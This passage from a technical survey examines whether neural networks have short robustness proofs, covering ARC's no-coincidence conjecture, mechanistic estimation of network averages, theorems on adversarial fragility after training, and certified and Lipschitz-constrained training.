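| about $n^{1.4}$ to $n^{1.5}$ | short ones exist, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds them |
| above $19n$ | witnesses of the same kind probably exist (heuristic argument) |
| $4.27n$ to $19n$ | witnesses of this kind probably do not exist (heuristic argument) |

The statement that a formula in the last row is unsatisfiable may be true but have no short proof. The 2013 paper suggests that for formulas with just above $4.27n$ clauses, trying every assignment may be the only way to prove unsatisfiability.

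We do not know which row is the right comparison for wide random networks. For radii between the one that known methods certify and the true adversarial distance, short robustness proofs might be easy to find with a better method, exist but be hard to find, or not exist.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A different approach starts from properties that random objects almost never have. Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, we would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates are all one-to-one functions.

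Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps strings of $3n$ bits to strings of $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every circuit $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
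- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

To see why $P$ would be a coincidence, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random permutation. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a probability of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this is already about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have property $P$, such as the one that flips every bit, but that circuit has an obvious structure that explains why. The conjecture is that every circuit with property $P$ has some structure that a short string can describe.

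$V$ may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the string $\pi$ is not a proof. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any visible pattern. Such a circuit has property $P$ by chance with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept every circuit with the property, so it probably has to accept "the first $n$ bits stay the same" as a sufficient explanation, in which case it also accepts the other 63%. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

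ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property of always returning 1. This failed partly because most sufficiently deep random circuits, like very deep random ReLU networks, compute a constant function, so always returning 1 is no coincidence. A verifier could also have done well by testing a few inputs, without any explanation.

### A version for neural networks

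Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They need networks whose outputs at different inputs are nearly independent. They prove, relying on an approximation for large widths, that deep networks have this property exactly when the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input.

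They follow the correlation between two inputs through the layers. If the correlation at one layer is $k$, the next layer turns it into

$$\mathcal C(k) = \frac{\mathbb E[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $k$. For uncorrelated inputs the result is $(\mathbb E\,\sigma)^2/\mathbb E[\sigma^2]$, so they stay uncorrelated only if the mean of $\sigma$ is zero. The plain ReLU has a positive mean, which causes the contraction that makes very deep ReLU networks nearly constant and disqualifies them as a test bed.

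Subtracting the ReLU's mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, from each neuron's output fixes this. Each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so after 20 layers it is about 0.2% of its original size. Tanh already has mean zero, so it doesn't need this correction.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, width $n$ and depth proportional to $\log n$. A network has their property $P$ if none of the $2^n$ inputs with coordinates $\pm 1$ produces an output vector whose coordinates are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

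The property that no input gives an all-negative output does not seem rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have none, so no verifier could accept every network with the property and still reject 99% of random ones. Requiring only the first half of the output coordinates to be negative would fix this, because the probability that no input meets the requirement would then be about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

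The evidence for independence also has a gap. The dependence between outputs is exponentially small for random reversible circuits of polynomial size, but Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that it is polynomially small for their networks. They note that a stronger result may require exponential width.

### What the conjecture would imply about robustness

Neither version of the conjecture mentions robustness, so its consequences for robustness are an inference. Under the conjecture, if an object has a property that random objects almost never have, there is a short explanation for it. For constant-depth networks, robustness at most inputs to perturbations much larger than $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is such a property. If a trained network had it, a broader form of the conjecture would suggest that some structure in the weights explains it and that a short string can identify that structure.

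Robustness at a single input is a much weaker coincidence. A random linear classifier has an adversarial distance above $5\|x\|/\sqrt d$ with probability about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, because its output at $x$ happens to be large. This probability is much larger than $e^{-2^n}$, and luck may be the only explanation for robustness of this kind.

Nearly all wide random networks are robust out to some fraction of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, and nearly all sufficiently deep ones give every input the same sign, so this ordinary robustness is not a coincidence. A verifier that accepts every network with one of these properties cannot also reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect short proofs in these cases, which are the ones where the known certificates are inadequate.

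Even where the conjecture applies, it guarantees only that $V$ accepts some explanation. That explanation need not be a robustness certificate, and it may not be possible to find it in polynomial time.

### Objections to the conjecture

One worry is that the conjecture is much stronger than its 99% figure suggests. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions in which the share of wrongly accepted circuits is as small as one likes. The assumption is roughly that one can translate between hard problems without landing almost entirely on the circuits that fool the verifier. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

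Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the extra assumption lacked a clear justification and that the stronger version also seemed plausible, since the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks. If it grew much more slowly, one could eliminate errors altogether, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which nobody has shown.

A related objection is that the conjecture is hard to test. Disproving it would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in computer science. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics and therefore unprovable from them, because one probably cannot rule out that some circuit has property $P$ purely by chance.

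Eric Neyman, also of ARC, argues that a disproof of the conjecture need not exhibit a counterexample. It could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. This answers the objection that nobody could ever exhibit one, since proving that a particular circuit has property $P$ would itself explain why. Neyman also reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property $P$ had very obvious structure. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because large circuits have far more room for structure that is hard to recognise.

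What counts as a coincidence could also depend on taste. Hilton proposes weighing a property's probability against the length of its description. About 1,000 properties can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of holding, about ten will hold without any reason. A property needs an explanation only if it is much less likely than its description length allows for. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if $P$ turned out not to be rare among random circuits.

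### Averages are easier than worst cases

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted its focus from rare properties to averages. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's size, that can be used to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning that an algorithm deduces it from the weights instead of extrapolating from sample outputs.

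The basic form of the principle is only that a suitable explanation exists. A second form is that an algorithm can also build the explanation alongside training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

For random weights, ARC has an estimator that doesn't need an explanation of the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate a given network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input. The method uses the network's actual weights to track an approximate distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer.

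In the simplest version of the idea, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so the input to a first-layer neuron with weights $w_i$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\|w_i\|$. The neuron's average output after the ReLU is $\|w_i\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying these averages by the next weight matrix gives the exact average input to each neuron in the second layer.

After that, the neurons' inputs are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the deviations with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and all higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian. A matrix multiplication transforms the cumulants exactly. For the activation function, they use a series of polynomials and drop the smaller terms. Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$, where $n$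 is the width.

Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. For small enough errors, the estimator reaches the same accuracy as sampling in a factor of $n$ less time. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, its advantage over sampling was a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The estimator often takes longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of optimisation for hardware.

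The estimator does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average became the probability of a large value. For probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, the estimator's relative error was below 30% with about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, and that many samples would usually include no such event.

None of this gives a robustness certificate. The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over weight draws, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. The estimator is also fast partly because it treats the correlations it does not track as negligible, whereas a certificate has to allow for their worst possible values.

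We would learn little about the worst point in a ball from even an exact average. For example, the random linear classifier with $d = 10{,}000$ is not robust on a ball whose radius is twice its adversarial distance, but its sign flips on only about $10^{-627}$ of the volume. An estimate of the average would have to be precise enough to distinguish that fraction from zero for us to detect the flips.

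## Networks after training

People want robustness proofs for trained networks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) points out that theorems about random weights cannot explain adversarial examples in trained networks. The newest of these theorems, such as Daniely and Mehalel's for convolutional networks, still assume random weights. Measurements are also inconclusive. De Palma and colleagues found that training left the $\ell_1$ adversarial distance of real images about the same on MNIST but cut it to a third on CIFAR10.

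A few theorems cover trained networks with one hidden layer. In this section, $N$ is the number of hidden neurons and $n$ is the number of training examples.

### When the weights barely move

A very wide network can fit its training data while each neuron's weights hardly change. Theorists call this lazy training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the network

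$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} a_s\,\sigma(w_s\cdot x),$$

where each $a_s$ is a fixed random sign and each $w_s$ starts with standard Gaussian entries. They call the network lazy if no $w_s$ has moved further than $C_0/\sqrt N$ from its starting point, for some constant $C_0$. Since $w_s$ starts with a length of about $\sqrt d$, this is a tiny relative change.

Take an input of length 1, chosen before the initial weights. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, every lazy network has an adversarial example one gradient step away, at a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$. The width has to satisfy

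$$\max\{d^{2.4},\, C\log(1/\gamma)\} \le N \le C' e^{d^{0.24}}.$$

The theorem covers all lazy networks at once, so it holds however the training algorithm uses the data. Even adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, cannot find a robust network in this region.

The proof shows that the weights move too little to invalidate the random-weight argument. The movement changes each of the $N$ neurons' contributions to the output by at most $C_0/N$, so the output changes by at most $C_0$. The gradient starts with a norm of order $\sqrt d$. Moving the weights changes it by at most $C_0$ directly, and by a small fraction of its norm through neurons that switch on or off, because only about $\sqrt N$ neurons can switch. The output therefore stays of constant size while the gradient keeps a norm of at least $\sqrt d/4$, and the function is still nearly linear over a short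 step.

The length of the step depends on $C_0$, and this dependence matters at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues trained lazy networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST images with 25 to 784 pixels. All the networks had a test error below 1%, and the step needed to flip an answer scaled like $1/\sqrt d$. The step was longer when the weights could move further. For adversarially trained networks with a width of 1,000 and $C_0 = 10$, accuracy under attack collapsed at a perturbation of about $5/\sqrt d$, which is 18% of the input's length at 784 pixels.

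Another experiment fixed the perturbation at 20% of the input's length and varied how far the weights could move. Networks became completely robust to the attack once the limit was slightly above $25/\sqrt N$. With 1,000 neurons, this lets each weight vector move about 0.8 from an initial length of 28. Such small movements are enough because training coordinates them. The random terms in the initial output mostly cancel, leaving an output with a typical size of 0.7, whereas the movements can push the output in one direction by up to $C_0 = 25$. The theorem only implies a small perturbation when $d$ is much larger than $C_0^2$, but here $C_0^2 = 625$ is close to $d = 784$.

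The width conditions are also demanding. With the unspecified constants set to 1, no width satisfies them until $d$ reaches about three million. So the theorem is good evidence that random networks stay fragile after very small weight changes in the limit of large $d$. Ordinary training, however, usually moves the weights further. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

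### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Training a network outside the lazy regime does not guarantee that it will be robust. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that training can end at a non-robust network even when a robust one fits the same data.

They rely on an earlier result about which of the many possible solutions training finds. Suppose that gradient flow on the weights minimises the logistic or exponential loss and reaches a point where the network classifies every training example correctly. The weights then keep growing, and their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

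$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,h(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all weights and biases and $y_i = \pm1$ is the label of $x_i$. Training thus favours networks that separate the two classes with small weights. (A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it need not be one.)

The theorem needs training examples that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Let all of them have norm $\sqrt d$, and let $p$ be the largest value of $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ for two different examples. If

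$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

and each label makes up at least a share $c$ of the examples, then a single vector of length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2n)})$ flips the network's answer on every training example. One adds the vector to the negative examples and subtracts it from the positive ones. It points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so it depends only on the data and works for every network at such a stationary point, whatever its width or initial weights.

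For balanced labels, this perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt n$ relative to the length of the input, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For random weights, the scale depended instead on the number of coordinates, $d$. The two scales agree if the examples are almost exactly perpendicular, since $n$ can then be proportional to $d$. For examples drawn at random from the sphere, $n$ can only be about $\sqrt d$, so the relative perturbation is of order $d^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10% for $d = 10{,}000$, far more than the 0.67% for a random linear classifier.

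An example from the paper shows why small weights can mean less robustness. Let $d = 10{,}000$, and let the $i$-th training example have the value 100 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive. Consider two networks with one neuron per example, each with output weight $\pm1$ according to the example's label:

- In the first network, neuron $j$ computes $\sigma(2u_j/\sqrt d - 1)$, where $u_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the input.
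- In the second, neuron $j$ computes $\sigma(u_j/\sqrt d)$.

Both networks output exactly 1 or $-1$ on every training example. In the first network, the bias of $-1$ keeps every neuron off except the example's own, and changing the output's sign takes a perturbation of length at least 50. In the second, all the other neurons are at the boundary between off and on. An attacker can change the sign with a perturbation of length about 1.4, which slightly raises the coordinates of 5,000 neurons of the opposite class and turns them on.

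Training favours the second kind of network because it can use smaller parameters. An input of length 100 multiplies the effect of a small weight vector by up to 100, but it doesn't multiply a bias, so the bias itself must be large to have the same effect. If we rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise the sum of squares, the sum is about 100 times larger for the robust network.

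Both networks have certificates that are easy to compute. For the fragile network, the product of spectral norms is 1, which certifies a radius of 1, or 71% of the adversarial distance. For the robust network, the product is 2, which certifies a radius of only 0.5. But each neuron in the robust network has an input of $1$ or $-1$ and a weight vector of length 0.02, so no neuron can switch within a distance of 50. The network is linear in that ball, which immediately proves robustness out to 50. In this example, the preference for small weights reduces robustness but doesn't make proofs harder to find.

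Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on random points with random labels, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, many more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one vector much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all of these. The perturbation size was almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000. However, they trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far longer than anyone trains in practice.

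Frei and colleagues extend these results from training examples to new inputs, for data in $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster has one label, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation at most 1 spreads the points around each centre. With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples, every network at a stationary point of the same problem classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. Yet a perturbation of length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$, where $c$ is now the smaller label's share of the clusters, flips nearly all of those classifications, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$.

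The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clusters, so near any input the network responds to only one direction. A linear classifier that sums the cluster centres, weighted by their labels, also classifies nearly every input correctly, but it responds to all $k$ directions at once. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network shares this weakness, although it need not be linear.

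The theorem covers few cases at ordinary sizes. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, its assumptions require $d$ to be at least about 1.4 million, even for two clusters. With $d = 10{,}000$, perpendicular centres and noise of only 0.01, the assumptions hold for up to 26 clusters. The linear classifier then has an adversarial distance of about $\sqrt{d/k} \approx 20$, a fifth of the input's length. Networks with one hidden layer can therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to random weights, but these theorems do not predict the very small perturbations that fool ordinary image classifiers.

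### Weights that training never changes

Some of the initial randomness can remain even when training changes the other weights a lot. If a pixel is black in every training image, gradient descent never changes the weights attached to it, because each update to a hidden neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs. For the same reason, it never changes the component of those weights along any direction perpendicular to all the training data.

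Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse this case. The data lie in a flat subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions perpendicular to it. Only the hidden layer trains, starting from Gaussian weights with variance $1/d$, and the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt N$. At any input in the subspace where $s$ neurons are on, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has norm at least

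$$\sqrt{\frac{s\,\ell}{2Nd}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. If half of the neurons are on and half of the dimensions are perpendicular, this is 0.35, and a typical value is 0.5. For an output of 5, linear extrapolation then gives an adversarial example at a distance of about 10, or 10% of the input's length when $d = 10{,}000$ and the norm is 100. Nothing in the training data resembles a move in that direction, so an image would look no more like the other class.

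Training makes this attack harder by raising the output at the training examples. But the logistic loss has little effect once an example is classified correctly by a clear margin. At an output of 5, the slope of the loss is below 1% of its maximum. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops before the smallest output exceeds the order of $(\log d)^2$.

They also prove that a perturbation can flip the sign of the output, which a large gradient alone does not guarantee. The perturbation has the same direction, up to sign, for every input in the subspace, and its size is proportional to the output. The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(N-1)\log(N^2d)$, which permits only about 20 neurons when $d = 10{,}000$.

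The unchanged weights also limit the certified radius. In the wide network with 1,000 input coordinates and 100,000 hidden neurons, training only the hidden layer on data that span 500 dimensions leaves half of the hidden matrix unchanged. That half has spectral norm 1.51 by itself, compared with 1.56 for the whole matrix before training, so the product of norms is still at least 479, whatever happens to the other half. If half the neurons are still on, an attack that uses only the unchanged directions can exploit a slope of about 22. The certified radius is therefore at most about one twentieth of the distance that this attack needs. This gap is about the same as for random weights, because the relevant weights are still random.

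Two simple remedies reduce the perpendicular gradient. The first is to initialise the weights with a variance of order $1/d^2$, which reduces the gradient to at most $1/\sqrt d$ and makes the corresponding perturbations about as large as the input. The second is to penalise large weights during training, which has the same effect over time because it multiplies the unchanged weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the gradient takes about 99,000 steps to reach the same bound.

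Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace then needed longer perturbations, but the length needed within the subspace hardly changed. Real images only approximately fit the assumption that data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. Because the remaining 5% lies in the other directions, training does change the weights along them, though probably slowly.

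### A preference for the simplest feature

The hope for short proofs rests on the assumptions that training favours simple functions and that those functions are robust. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests both assumptions on trained networks. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

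Their main synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, each of which alone predicts the label perfectly. In the first, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between $-1$ and $-0.1$, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so a classifier needs four linear pieces to separate them. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so the network does not receive them as separate inputs.

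To find out which features a network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' AUC (a measure of how well the outputs separate the classes, where 1 is perfect) to 0.50, which is chance level. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once left the AUC at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 complex features. But when they removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

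Image classifiers behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the photographs alone.

This preference makes the networks fragile. A classifier that uses only the simple feature has an adversarial distance of at most 1, however large $d$ is, whereas one that takes a vote across all $d$ features has a distance of order $\sqrt d$, because an attacker has to change a large share of them. Attacks confirmed that the trained networks use only the simple feature. The perturbation that Shah and colleagues found for the synthetic dataset put 99.6% of its budget into that feature.

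The networks used only the simple feature even when this reduced their accuracy. In a version where that feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex features still gave 100%, the networks scored about 95%. Adversarial training made them somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

This is stronger evidence against the second premise than the parity function, which is simple but almost never computed by random networks. Here training produces a simple function even though a more robust one is available. The main reservation is that Shah and colleagues designed the datasets to contain one feature much simpler than the rest. Natural images may contain many similarly simple features, and a network that combines them would be less fragile.

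Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result that lets us check the third premise. The data have one coordinate equal to $\pm1$ that gives the label, one more complex feature, and $d-2$ coordinates of Gaussian noise. In a trained network with one hidden layer, each neuron's weight on the simple coordinate is about $2/\sqrt N$ in size, and its other weights together are smaller by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{\log d}$. For large $d$, the product of spectral norms is therefore about 2. The output is about 1 at a typical input, so the certified radius is about 0.5, half the adversarial distance of about 1.

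The product of norms is a good certificate here because the theorem assumes very small initial weights, with variance $1/(dN\log^4 d)$, and training adds little noise. So a trained network can be fragile and easy to certify, like the random linear classifier.

### Networks trained to be certified

Certified training computes a provable upper bound on the worst loss within a ball around each example and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss at the worst point an attack finds, and that loss is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball.

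Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any way to compute the upper bound. On the wide random network it certified a radius of 0.006, while an attack needed a radius of 1, but training can adjust the weights to make the intervals much tighter. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that these loose bounds have worked better for training than more precise ones because they vary more smoothly as the weights change. Training with interval bounds alone makes networks easy to verify but much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Recent methods therefore train with both interval bounds and adversarial examples, then verify the finished network with branch and bound.

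De Palma adds a second, adversarially trained network, called the teacher. The certified network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features while interval bounds keep it easy to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's outputs instead, which raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over imitating features. Both papers use $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and describe a remaining loss of ordinary accuracy.

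The comparison between teacher and student shows that resisting attacks and having a proof are different properties. Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate than certified ones and withstand attacks better, but De Palma reports that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time. The students have far more certificates than their teachers. Some of the teachers' certificates may be missing because there are adversarial examples that no attack has found. In the other cases, the teacher would be robust, but no short proof of this would be known.

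Certificates for the Euclidean norm take even less computation in Lipschitz-constrained networks. The layers of these networks never increase the distance between two inputs, so the certificate $|h(x)|/L$ needs no separate calculation of the spectral norms. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing the certificate takes only one run of the network.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build such networks with up to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. Instead of ReLUs, the networks take the absolute value of some coordinates and leave the others unchanged, which also preserves length. Each square Gaussian layer with ReLUs loosens the product-of-norms certificate by a factor of about 2.8. Orthogonal layers with absolute values avoid this loss, so depth does not make the certificate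 useless.

The table gives their best results for three datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of the stated radius. The radii assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (with synthetic training images) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
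| CIFAR-100 (with synthetic training images) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

BRONet, a 2025 network that Hu and colleagues use for comparison, has 87.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.5% certified accuracy at the largest radius. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Training for a radius of 1 reduces these to 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is small on CIFAR-10 but large on ImageNet, the harder dataset.

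A typical CIFAR-10 image has norm about 30, so $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is about 0.54, and a random linear classifier has a median adversarial distance of about 0.36. The largest radius in the table is only slightly above this benchmark for random weights. Ordinary trained networks do much worse. Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbations of about 0.02% of the norm for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, while LipNeXt is certified at 24 times that distance for 82% of images.

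Some accurate networks therefore have certificates that can be found with little compute, at least at these radii. This supports a weaker version of the hope, in which the developer chooses the architecture and training method to make proofs easy. It does not show that ordinary training produces such networks, and the difficulty of verifying adversarially trained networks suggests that it usually doesn't. The successes also fit the idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture that unusual properties have structural explanations, since the orthogonal matrices are a deliberate part of the networks' structure.

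### Proofs based on what a network has learned

A proof about a network that was not trained for certification has to use whatever structure training happened to produce. Gross and colleagues tested this approach most directly by proving how accurate small transformers are. The transformers find the largest of four numbers by attending most to it and copying it, and the shorter proofs use this mechanism to avoid checking every input.

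The first reduction in computation was very large and lowered the guaranteed accuracy only slightly, while the next was much smaller and lowered it a lot. But Gross and colleagues also found that a more faithful account of the mechanism gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This supports a limited form of the third premise, that understanding a trained network can make a short proof better. However, the transformers are tiny, the task has a known exact algorithm, and people had to work out the mechanism before they could write the proofs. These results are therefore not enough to support the fourth premise, that an algorithm can find the proof quickly.

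Weights that look like noise weaken the shortest proofs, just as they weaken certificates for random networks. Initial weights that training never changes are one possible source of such noise in ReLU networks, according to Melamed and colleagues' theorem. If these weights are a large part of the problem, smaller initial weights or stronger regularisation should make networks easier to certify even without certified training, though noise introduced by training would remain.
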